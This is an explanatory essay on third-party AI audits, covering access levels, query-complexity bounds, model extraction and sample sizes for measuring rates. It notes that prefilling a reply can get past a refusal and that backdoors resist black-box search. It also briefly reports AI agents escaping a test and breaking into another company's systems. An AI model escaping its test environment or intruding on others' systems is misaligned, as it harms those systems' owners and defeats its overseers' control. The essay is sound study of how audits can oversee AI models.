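# How Many Queries, and What Kind of Access, Third-Party AI Auditors Need

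## What auditors ask of a model and what access they can be given

In a third-party audit of an AI model, someone other than the developer examines the model to answer a stated question about how it behaves. The audit may check a developer's claim or make a new measurement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who engages them: internal auditors belong to the organisation they examine, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no such tie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" more loosely, for independent outsiders whether or not the company pays them. The looser sense suits AI because developers typically grant access to non-public information by private contract.

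Outside auditors can often only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Researchers can sometimes use learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how functions can be inferred from examples, to prove that no method of learning about the model this way succeeds with fewer than a given number of queries. Other researchers study how much the same outputs would help someone copy the model. Both the number of queries needed and the usefulness of the outputs for copying depend on what the auditor wants to know and what the developer lets the auditor see.

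### Rates, rare behaviour and full descriptions

An auditor of a chatbot that gives patients medical advice may want to know how often its answers are acceptable, or how often it refuses to answer. Each of these is a single number, an average over a stated collection of inputs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on patients' questions about respiratory illness. Its reviewers judged 132 of 150 replies from ChatGPT-5.5 clinically acceptable, which is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 92.3%. A different collection of questions could give a different rate. The average also gives little information about the worst replies, and five of the 150 contained a major safety error.

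A question about existence is whether the chatbot ever does a particular thing, such as telling a parent to give a small child an adult dose. One example proves that it does, but proving that it never does is far harder, because the claim covers every input, including those nobody has tried. The bad advice may appear only after an odd trigger, such as an unusual misspelling of a drug's name. Auditors therefore tend to report the weaker finding that their search turned up no example. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for a three-week audit at their lowest level of assurance: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

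The most ambitious request is for a full description of how the chatbot will reply to any input. An auditor who had one could answer every question about rates or existence without querying the chatbot again. The 150 replies on respiratory illness are enough to estimate a rate to within a few percentage points. They settle a question about existence only if they happen to contain an example, and they leave the chatbot's replies to nearly all other inputs unknown.

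### The ladder of access

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it passes the text so far through many layers of computation to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A developer can show or hide each of these stages, so there are different levels of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats these levels as cumulative, starting with the text of the reply, then adding token probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one from the output inward.

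At the lowest level of access, the auditor sends text and reads text. A chatbot may have filters before and after the model, and an auditor who meets a refusal cannot tell which part of the system produced it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list several extras that they still count as black-box access. The auditor may be able to switch the filters off, query a "helpful-only" version trained without harmlessness training, query snapshots from earlier in training, or read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its reply). This reasoning can show whether a chatbot that failed to name a dangerous drug combination did not know it or declined to say.

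Each reply a text-only auditor reads is one random draw from the replies the model could give, under settings the developer chose. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports that Google's Gemini, asked the same questions about cancer drugs three times each, sometimes refused once, twice or all three times. Even a fixed question therefore has a probability of refusal, which an auditor can't estimate from a single try. Any auditor can repeat a question, but one with sampling control can also set the temperature, which affects how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, or replay a draw with the same random numbers. The auditor can also write the opening words of the reply and let the model continue. Starting the reply with "The highest dose you can safely take is" may get an answer from a chatbot that would otherwise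 have refused.

An auditor who can only read replies may need many queries to see an unlikely token. If the chatbot, when naming a dose, gives a probability of 0.001 to a figure ten times too high, that auditor will see the wrong figure about once in a thousand replies. An auditor who can see token probabilities can find the 0.001 probability with one query, if the interface lists more than the few most likely tokens. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to make estimates less noisy, because the auditor works directly with the model's distribution and needs fewer samples.

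Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes, layer by layer, before it produces probabilities. They can contain information that never appears in the reply. An auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read them. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four open language models to distinguish lies from honest replies, and found that access to one hidden layer was crucial. For the medical chatbot, a probe might detect reassuring answers that the model internally represents as false.

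The weights are the numbers fixed during training. An auditor who can use them can compute every activation for any input, as well as gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a given reply. With gradients, the auditor can work backwards from a dangerous dose towards a phrasing that makes the model give it, instead of guessing at phrasings. Charnock and colleagues point out that the weights need not leave the developer's servers for this, because auditors can run their tests through an interface or on site.

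In fine-tuning, the auditor trains the model a little further on chosen examples. Safety training may have made the chatbot decline questions about lethal doses without removing the underlying information, and a short run of fine-tuning can reveal what remains, which reading the model may miss. A developer can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights, so Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. They reserve white-box access for auditors who may also choose the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

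Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal quantities, and white-box access includes the weights. The boundaries differ between papers. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box. The term "grey-box" in an audit report is therefore not very informative unless the report also lists what the auditors could do.

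Auditors can also be given documents and training data, which are not part of the ladder. Charnock and colleagues sort them into four groups (training data, the set-up in which the model runs, the developer's own test results, and safety measures) and grade each from minimal to comprehensive. For training data, the minimal grade includes a list of excluded topics, and the comprehensive grade lets auditors query the datasets under controls. Even a modest disclosure helps. For example, the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation, can show whether the chatbot avoids talking about doses because it was instructed to. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to incident reports, board minutes, interviews with staff and complaints from users. Complaints could lead an auditor to a dangerous answer that thousands of random queries would miss.

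Documents about a model and access to the model cannot substitute for each other. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, remains very hard to find by black-box queries even for an auditor who has the whole training set. In practice, an auditor may get one without the other. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the three could not query the main model involved.

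### Counting queries

A query is one input to a model together with the model's answer. The query complexity of a question is the smallest number of queries with which any method can answer it to a stated accuracy and confidence. Yan and Zhang (2022) frame auditing this way in *Active Fairness Auditing*. Their auditor knows which family of models the company's model belongs to, but not which member it is, and sends queries until it can estimate some property of the model to within a chosen margin. The property they study is the difference in how the model treats two groups of people.

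Suppose that parents ask the chatbot for the dose of a certain painkiller for a child aged from 1 to 15, and that it refuses below some cut-off age and answers from that age on. There are 16 possible models, including one that refuses at every age and one that never refuses. These 16 form the hypothesis class, the set of models that the auditor considers possible before asking anything. A query about age 8 rules out eight of them, whether the chatbot answers or refuses. If the queries are adaptive, meaning that the auditor chooses each one based on the responses so far, four are enough to find the cut-off. An auditor who had to choose every query in advance would need all 15 ages, because models with neighbouring cut-offs respond differently at only one age.

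No method can tell 16 models apart with three yes-or-no queries, because three answers have only eight possible outcomes. A result like this, which rules out every method at once, is called a lower bound.

Four queries give an exact answer. If the auditor wants only the share of the 15 ages at which the chatbot refuses, and accepts an error of up to 0.1, two queries are enough. They leave four neighbouring cut-offs, whose shares span 0.2, so an estimate in the middle of that range is off by at most 0.1. The error that the auditor will accept is called epsilon (ε).

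The number of queries needed depends heavily on the assumption of a cut-off. If the chatbot might refuse at any combination of ages, the hypothesis class grows from 16 models to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. To be sure that the chatbot refuses at every age, the auditor now needs all 15 queries, since after 14 refusals the remaining age may be the exception. Fifteen is the worst case, set by the hardest model in the class. If the chatbot answers at every age, one query is enough to expose it.

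Chance also affects an audit when the auditor picks inputs at random or the model's replies vary, because an unlucky sample can mislead. Delta (δ) is the highest probability the auditor will accept that the estimate is off by more than ε. In the test on respiratory illness, the interval for ChatGPT-5.5 extends about six percentage points below the estimate and four above, so ε is roughly 0.06 and δ is 0.05.

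### Copying a model from its answers

The answers that help an auditor assess a model can also help someone copy it. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or building a working copy of it, from its answers to queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that developers worry about extraction because whoever holds the copy can study it offline, or retrain it for harmful ends, without the original's access controls and usage limits.

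Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, rank the possible goals of someone copying a model. The exact weights of many networks cannot be recovered from the model's answers, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out changes no output. The most a copyist can get from the answers is a functionally equivalent copy, one that agrees with the original on every input, which is the same as the auditor's full description. Fidelity requires agreement only on the inputs of interest, including the original's mistakes. Accuracy requires only that the copy do the task well. An auditor would need a copy that kept a chatbot's mistakes, although a rival who wants to sell medical advice would prefer one without them.

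Recovering a model's parameters is different from imitating its behaviour, as *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also recognises. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20, up to symmetries of the kind just described, but that layer alone can't answer patients' questions. Imitation is usually done by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A rival could send the chatbot a hundred thousand patients' questions, train a model on the replies, and have a useful product with none of the original's weights. Distillation can work from text alone, whereas Carlini and colleagues relied on interfaces that gave out token probabilities or let users adjust the scores behind them.

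### Four views and three disputes

There are roughly four views on how much access auditors should have. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to make ordinary queries, which are best suited to measuring rates and averages, though they grant that black-box audits have blind spots. Others want token probabilities and control over sampling, so that each query yields more information. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), for instance, an auditor who can choose a generator's random numbers needs far fewer calls to it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have the weights, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) supports them with a mathematical argument about models used in situations that testing barely sampled. Many developers want to keep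 access as narrow as possible because a model's answers can help others copy it, and OpenAI and Google both tightened their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues disclosed an attack of this kind.

These views differ on three points. The first is whether an audit must still hold if the developer later changes the model or gives the auditor different answers from everyone else. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays correct for every model that agrees with the answers the auditor saw, which is a stricter requirement than accuracy at the time of the audit. The second is whether worst-case bounds describe the models that companies build. Goyal and colleagues doubt that the trade-offs between access, queries and computing power follow clean formulas, and measure them by experiment instead. The third is whether a thorough audit must reveal the model. Ajarra and Basu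 (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, argue that an audit of a single property need not, and propose a method that estimates bias from comparisons between groups without reconstructing the model.

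## Why no realistic number of queries describes a model completely

All four views of access share the premise that an auditor who can only query a large model will not end up with a complete description of it. Part of the reason is the argument that three yes-or-no answers are too few to tell 16 chatbots apart, which applies to any number of candidates and any kind of answer.

### Counting the answers

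Suppose the auditor starts with N candidate models and each answer can take at most 2ᵇ different values (b bits). The first answer sorts the candidates into at most 2ᵇ groups. The largest group holds at least N/2ᵇ candidates, and if the real model is among them, that many remain. In the worst case, each later answer also shrinks the list by at most a factor of 2ᵇ, so getting down to one candidate takes at least log₂(N)/b queries, even if the queries are adaptive. Guessing barely helps, because if every candidate is equally likely, an auditor who stops 100 yes-or-no answers short of the bound has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of naming the right model.

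A language model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 14 gigabytes of weights, or 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits. If every setting of those bits counts as a candidate, log₂(N) is 1.12 × 10¹¹, and the bound depends on what the model returns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each returned token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits.

| What each query returns | Most bits per answer | Fewest queries |
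|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 112 billion |
| A reply of 1,000 tokens | about 16,600 | about 6.7 million |
| A full vector of 100,000 logits, 16 bits each | 1.6 million | 70,000 |

Collecting the yes-or-no answers at one per second would take about 3,500 years. The other two figures are more feasible. If a million tokens cost $10, the 6.7 million replies would cost about $67,000, so the counting bound alone does not make a full description impractical.

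These figures need several corrections, not all in the same direction. N is too large, because many settings of the weights produce the same model. Besides rescaling a neuron's weights, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, one can reorder the neurons within a layer or add a neuron that never affects the output. Reordering makes little difference to the count. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 2¹¹⁸'⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, so 32 such layers account for about 3.8 million of the 112 billion bits. Other cases where different weights produce the same model may be much more common, and it is unclear how many distinct models remain.

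N also shrinks if the auditor already knows something about the model. If the company had taken a published model and trained only 20 million added parameters, 3.2 × 10⁸ bits would be unknown, and the bound for 1,000-token replies would fall to about 19,000 queries.

The estimates of b are also too high. A language model computes all its logits from the numbers in its last hidden layer, perhaps 4,096 of them. Someone who knows how the final layer works can reconstruct all the logits from about 4,096 of them, so a logit vector carries at most 4,096 × 16, or 65,536 bits. That raises the bound from 70,000 vectors to about 1.7 million. A text reply would carry 16.6 bits per token only if every token were equally likely at every step. Real text is far more predictable, and part of its variation comes from random sampling, which gives the auditor no information about the weights.

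Even a corrected bound gives only the minimum number of queries, and an auditor may need far more. The minimum would be enough for a learner who could ask any yes-or-no question, a setting that Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) studied, because that learner could ask for the weights one bit at a time. An auditor can only submit inputs, and there may be no input that splits the remaining candidate models evenly.

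### One input among a billion

Suppose patients fill in a form with 30 yes-or-no items before a medical chatbot advises them, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice for exactly one of the 2³⁰ possible forms. There are 2³⁰ candidate models, one for each form, so the counting bound is 30 queries. But Angluin (1988) proved in *Queries and Concept Learning* that with n items the auditor needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case to identify the model, which is 1,073,741,823 queries for 30 items.

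In the proof, an opponent answers the auditor's queries without deciding in advance which form is the dangerous one. The opponent keeps a list of all the forms, answers "safe" to every query, and crosses off the form queried. While two forms remain on the list, every answer so far is consistent with either being the dangerous one. Each query removes at most one form, so the auditor has to query nearly all of them. Angluin calls a question about a single input a membership query. The auditor needs the same number of queries even if it may also name a form and ask whether it is the dangerous one.

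The auditor could end the search with a single question if they could propose a list of forms and someone who knew the model had to point out any dangerous form missing from it. No number of ordinary queries can do this, though a developer's incident report might.

Angluin's argument also applies whenever the candidate models all answer "yes" on some shared set of inputs and no two of them both answer "yes" on any other input. With N such candidates, an auditor who must identify the model exactly needs N − 1 membership queries in the worst case.

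Jagielski and colleagues constructed small neural networks whose logits reveal no more per query than Angluin's one-bit answers. Each network outputs exactly zero except in one tiny region of its inputs. For each of k input numbers, three neurons together produce a positive signal only when the number falls within a narrow range. The network adds up these k signals, each at most 1, and subtracts k − 1, so the total is positive only if all k numbers are in range at once. If each number has p possible values, there are pᵏ non-overlapping regions and hence pᵏ candidate networks, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them.

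Pixels in an ordinary image have 256 possible values. With k = 10, exactly copying a network with a hidden layer of 30 neurons can take about 2⁸⁰ (1.2 × 10²⁴) queries, even if every query returns full logits. The bound does not apply to anyone who can observe more than inputs and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a network by measuring the power consumption of the processor running it.

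On two-layer networks without such hidden regions, the same paper's attack needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Exact extraction can therefore require a number of queries close to the counting bound, or exponentially more, depending on which networks the auditor has to allow for.

### Settling for an approximation

A function that always returns zero would differ from the 30-neuron network on about one input in 10²⁴. That is accurate enough for many purposes, and learning theory mostly studies approximate descriptions like this. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) called a class of rules learnable if some method can, in a feasible number of steps, produce a rule that is very probably almost right. Valiant's learner can make queries but also receives typical positive examples, because without them it would need an exponential search to find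 a rule that holds for only one input.

In the version that Angluin uses, examples are drawn at random from some distribution of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule must disagree with the true one on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, shows that (1/ε) ln(N/δ) random examples are enough for a class of N candidate rules, and that the learner may pick any candidate that agrees with all of them.

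With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,400 forms for the chatbot with 30 items, compared with a billion for exact identification. But an approximate description can omit the behaviour that a safety audit is meant to find. If fewer than one patient in a hundred fills in the dangerous form, the auditor may never see it and may name the wrong form, yet still meet the standard.

For the model with 7 billion parameters, the same formula gives 7.8 trillion random queries. That would be enough to predict one yes-or-no behaviour, such as whether the model refuses, on 99% of inputs. Far fewer might be enough, since many of the candidates may refuse nearly the same inputs.

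The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a better measure of how varied a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Chatbots that refuse below some cut-off age have a VC dimension of 1, because at any single age some of them refuse and others answer, but none answers a younger child and refuses an older one. If the chatbot might refuse at any combination of the 15 ages, the VC dimension is 15. A class of N models has a VC dimension of at most log₂(N).

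Blumer and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable from random examples, whatever their distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A network with finitely many possible weights always has a finite VC dimension, so the only difficulty with large models is the number of examples needed. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues showed in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that at least (D − 1)/(32ε) examples are necessary, where D is the VC dimension and ε is the allowed error. This bound holds when D is at least 2, ε is at most 1/8 and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding that error, is at most 1/100.

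The proof uses an awkward distribution in which one input is very common and D − 1 rare inputs share a total probability of 8ε. Of (D − 1)/(32ε) random examples, only about (D − 1)/4 are expected to fall on rare inputs, which usually leaves at least half of the rare inputs unseen. The class contains models with every pattern of answers on these inputs, so the examples give no information about the missing answers, however much computing power the learner has. Averaged over those models, any guess about an unseen input is wrong half the time. In that case, the expected error is at least 8ε × ½ × ½, or 2ε.

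If the VC dimension of the large model's refusals equaled its number of parameters, learning them to within 1% would take at least 22 billion random examples for some distribution of inputs. The true dimension could be lower or higher. An auditor who chooses queries may need far fewer examples, as with the age cut-offs, where each query halves the range. But the number needed still depends on how varied the class is. Maass and Turán's *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models* gives lower bounds in terms of the VC dimension even for learners who choose their inputs and may also submit complete guesses for correction.

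### When computation is the obstacle

In some cases a modest number of answers would contain enough information to identify the model, but working out which model it was would take too much computation. Valiant explained this using cryptography. A good cipher remains secure even if an attacker can choose messages and see them encrypted. Someone who could learn the encryption rule from such queries, even approximately, would have broken the cipher. So if good ciphers exist, some rules that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn.

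Suppose a secret 256-bit key determines a function whose yes-or-no outputs look random. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, and about 300 answers would almost certainly rule out every key but the right one. Finding that key might still require trying the keys one by one, which no computer could finish.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, extended this argument to neural networks that take real numbers as inputs. They started with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random ones, even when it can choose the inputs. A fairly small network can compute such a function. They added layers that round each real input to 0 or 1 and push the output to zero when an input is too close to the rounding threshold. The learner may query any real numbers, but the secret key affects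 the answer only through the function's value on the rounded bits, so the wider choice of inputs gives no advantage.

It follows that no efficient learner can get the average squared error down to 1/16 on normally distributed inputs for every network in the class. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. The result rests on unproved assumptions from cryptography. It holds for networks with six hidden layers under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that certain number-theoretic values are indistinguishable from random ones. It holds for networks of some fixed depth if Learning with Errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong, is hard.

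Networks with fewer layers are hard to learn only under narrower conditions. Chen and colleagues prove, under a related assumption, that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to a single hidden layer if the answers contain a little random noise. Without noise, a learner who can choose the queries can learn any network with one hidden layer efficiently. Choosing the queries therefore matters a great deal for the shallowest networks, but under these assumptions it stops being enough somewhere between one and six hidden layers.

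Chen and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on a cryptographic assumption. It applies to methods that use the data only through noisy averages, including noisy versions of gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. To learn some networks with two hidden layers, these methods need either unrealistic precision or a number of averages that grows faster than any fixed power of the input size. This limit is relevant to distillation, which trains the copy by gradient descent, but only for the hard networks in the proof.

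Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even when the weights of both are known. An efficient method that worked for all such pairs would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known, such as subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up exactly to a target.

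Jagielski and colleagues turn each instance of subset sum, the problem of whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to a target, into a network with one input per number. Each input is 1 if its number is selected and 0 if not. Three hidden neurons produce a non-zero output only when the selection hits the target. No selection hits the target if and only if the network is equivalent to one that always returns zero. With 100 numbers there are 2¹⁰⁰ selections. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but none is known to be efficient for every list.

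The proof applies to the worst case, and many pairs of networks are easy to compare. Still, it shows that even a complete description has limits. Someone who has the weights can compute the reply to any given input, but may have no feasible way to answer a question about all inputs.

### Why an audit has to name a property

An auditor who can't describe the whole model has to decide in advance what to find out about it. Yan and Zhang, for example, study the difference in how a model treats two groups. Estimating that difference to within ε takes a number of random queries proportional to 1/ε², however many parameters the model has.

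Learning the model first can take fewer queries than random sampling if the model class is simple enough. Yan and Zhang give the example of linear classifiers, which add up d weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Under favourable distributions of inputs, an auditor can learn one with about d log(1/ε) chosen queries. With 10 features and ε = 0.001, that is about 70 queries, ignoring constant factors, compared with a million for random sampling. For a model with billions of parameters, learning the model first usually takes more queries than random sampling.

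Limiting an audit to one named property doesn't help if that property depends on a single input. An auditor who asks whether the chatbot ever gives dangerous advice faces the same search through a billion forms as in Angluin's example. The argument for giving auditors access to the weights rests largely on query bounds for this kind of rare behaviour.

These theorems hold whatever the purpose of the queries, so they apply equally to an auditor and to someone trying to steal the model. Chen and colleagues mention model extraction as a reason for studying learning from queries. For the networks in these proofs, a developer need not fear that an audit with a feasible number of queries will reveal enough to copy the model exactly.

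The protection is weaker against a thief who will accept an approximate copy. The exponential bound applies only to exact extraction, and the cryptographic result covers approximate copying only for networks built around a secret key. Language models seem to have more regular structure than those networks. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that models with one such regularity can be learned approximately from a feasible number of logit queries.

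## The view that ordinary queries are enough to measure rates and averages

An auditor who wants to measure one rate, such as how often a chatbot refuses to answer patients, can ignore almost everything else about the model. The case for black-box access is strongest for such questions. Cen and Alur want every auditor to have at least query access, and would make any further access depend on what the auditor is trying to establish.

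### Why queries come first

Cen and Alur compare queries with three other things a company could open to an auditor: its training data, its training procedure, and the model's architecture without the weights. Each can be useful. For example, around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula might have made the company justify that choice. But of the four, only queries, which Cen and Alur liken to crash-testing a car, show how the finished model will treat a particular patient. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave differently.

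Their other reasons are practical. California's privacy law requires risk assessments but does not oblige a business to divulge trade secrets in them, and European data protection law limits what auditors may do with personal data. An auditor who only sends queries does not see the code or training records, so a company has less reason to refuse. Queries also make audits easier to standardise. A test that uses only inputs and outputs works on many companies' models, and it still works after a developer changes the architecture, provided their format stays the same. The test is cheap enough to repeat, and the auditor can include cases that have not yet come up in practice.

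Cen and Alur say that a black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. By contrast, auditing human recruiters the same way would mean gathering everyone involved in hiring, giving them a stack of applications and hoping that they decide as they normally would. The claim about AI systems is too strong, because it holds only if the auditor and the public are using the same system, and Cen and Alur list ways of ensuring this among the problems left for future work.

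### How many queries a rate takes

Suppose the auditor draws n patient questions at random from a stated collection and records a 1 for each refusal and a 0 for each answer. The true refusal rate is p, and the observed rate is p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts an upper bound on the chance that p̂ differs from p by ε or more. The proof has three steps.

1. Write Xᵢ for the i-th result and pick any positive number s. The observed rate is too high by at least ε exactly when e^(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least e^(snε). A positive quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. Because the draws are independent, the probability is therefore at most e^(−snε) · M(s)ⁿ, where M(s) is the average of e^(s(X − p)) for a single query.
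2. The logarithm of M(s) starts at 0 with a slope of 0. Its second derivative is always the variance of some quantity that takes only the values 0 and 1, which can't exceed 1/4. So ln M(s) is at most s²/8.
3. The bound is now e^(n(s²/8 − sε)), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, which doubles the total.

The chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is thus at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a tolerance of five percentage points at 95% confidence, n is 3.689/0.005, or 738 queries after rounding up, regardless of the model's size.

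| What the auditor estimates | Tolerance | Confidence | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 5 points | 95% | 738 |
| One rate | 5 points | 99.9% | 1,521 |
| 100 rates on the same inputs, all within tolerance | 5 points | 95% | 1,659 |
| One rate | 1 point | 95% | 18,445 |
| Gap between two groups, each rate estimated separately | 5 points | 95% | 3,506 per group |

An auditor needs few extra queries to raise confidence but many to raise precision. An auditor measuring 100 rates might score the same replies for refusals, warnings, recommendations to see a doctor and so on. The calculation works only if the auditor chooses the questions in advance. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic guarantees, and that repeated tests, even on fresh data, produce more false alarms overall.

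To measure the gap between two groups, the auditor can estimate each group's rate to within 2.5 points, with a 2.5% chance of failure for each estimate. This takes 3,506 queries per group. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference reduces this to 1,476 per group, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. With either method, halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of queries needed.

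Real audits often have a smaller margin of error than the formula gives, because the formula has to cover the worst case, a rate of 50%. For the 150 replies on respiratory illness, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 11 points. The published interval was about half as wide because a rate near 88% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%.

The guarantee covers only the collection of inputs that the auditor sampled. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, shows how much this can matter. Under the city's rules, auditors must use historical data from real applicants, and may use other test data only when there is too little of it for a statistically significant result. The rules do not specify how to create the test data, and Cen and Alur point out that different methods could lead to very different results.

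Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the model did not learn from the test inputs. A chatbot that has memorised the answers to a public set of medical questions will do better on them than on patients' own questions. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies evaluation when the test set may have been part of the training data. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on that test set can evaluate the model accurately if and only if the distribution is close to one with few distinct inputs. Querying additional inputs helps in some natural cases. An auditor can avoid the problem by writing new questions or collecting them after training has ended.

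Even a perfectly drawn sample measures only an average. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in 100,000 replies, its rate of dangerous advice rises by a thousandth of a percentage point, far too little for any audit in the table to detect.

### From an estimate to a verdict

A regulator usually wants a decision as well as a number. Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption (the null hypothesis) and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. They argue that this presumption works like a legal one and determines who bears the burden of proof.

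Suppose the law allows a gap of up to five percentage points between how often a hiring tool recommends men and women. An auditor tests 300 applicants from each group and finds a gap of eight points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is 11 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 19 points in the same direction to three points in the opposite direction. The tool therefore passes if the law presumes compliance, but stays banned if the law presumes a violation.

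The presumption also affects how much a company will disclose. A company presumed compliant gains nothing by handing over more data, since a small amount can't overturn the presumption. Local Law 144 does not specify its presumption or how far back the historical data must go. Cen and Alur conclude that, if the law presumes compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as possible. They also find a flaw in its requirement for a "statistically significant" audit. A test can reject a presumption with statistical significance but can never confirm one, so an employer with a fair tool could supply data forever without meeting the requirement.

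False accusations and missed violations may call for different tests. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) presents one test for formally certifying a violation, which limits false accusations, and others for early warning, which are designed to miss fewer violations. A regulator could use the early-warning tests to decide which companies to examine more closely.

Cen and Alur use the same framework to decide when queries are not enough. Once the auditor has written down the requirement, the acceptable error rates and the test's assumptions, they can see what information is missing. For Local Law 144, the auditor needs to know the distribution of applicants and how often the tool selects people from each group, so black-box access is probably sufficient. Black-box access would not show what the developer intended or why the tool rejected a particular applicant.

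### When chosen questions beat random ones

Random sampling does not use what the auditor knows about the model. Yan and Zhang studied how many fewer queries an auditor would need if it chose them, and answered the question almost completely for linear classifiers whose inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each group. Such a classifier separates "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary. A change of coordinates can centre a group on the origin and give it the same spread in every direction. The share of the group that gets a "yes" then depends only on how far the boundary is from the origin and which side the origin is on.

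The auditor first queries the origin to find which side of the boundary it is on. Then, for each of the d features, the auditor uses binary search along that feature's axis to find the point mᵢ where the boundary crosses it. The distance from the origin to the boundary is 1/√(Σ 1/mᵢ²). Axes that the boundary crosses very far from the origin hardly affect this sum, so the auditor can skip them.

With 10 features, following these steps takes about 240 queries to find one group's rate to within 2.5 points. Two such estimates give the gap between groups to within five points. Random sampling needs 1,476 queries per group for the same precision, even by the less demanding calculation. With 200 features, the search takes about 7,000 queries per group, so the auditor should sample at random instead. Choosing whichever method needs fewer queries takes on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries, ignoring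 logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can do substantially better on this problem.

They also prove a bound for model classes in general, where d is now the VC dimension of the class. If d is at least 1,600, ε is at most 1/40, and the auditor's budget is below a certain constant times min(d, 1/ε²), then for some model in the class and some distribution of inputs, the estimate is off by more than ε with probability above 1/8.

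The proof uses inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, and sets the model's answer to each one by tossing a slightly biased coin. The answer to one input then gives no information about the next, so choosing inputs carefully is no better than choosing them at random. The auditor is estimating the coin's bias, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. So when d is much larger than 1/ε², random sampling is close to the best possible method for the worst model in the class.

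Knowing the hypothesis class helps only if it lets the auditor infer some answers from others. For the chatbot with a cut-off age, a refusal at age 8 implies a refusal at every younger age. Knowing that a chatbot is a transformer with 7 billion parameters rules out very little. The VC dimension of such a class is unknown, but it is probably far more than 1,600, the value of 1/ε² at a tolerance of 2.5 points. If so, the general bound is about 1/ε², and knowing the architecture does not lower it. Ajarra and Basu have since derived bounds from a complexity measure specific to the property under audit, answering a question that Yan and Zhang left open.

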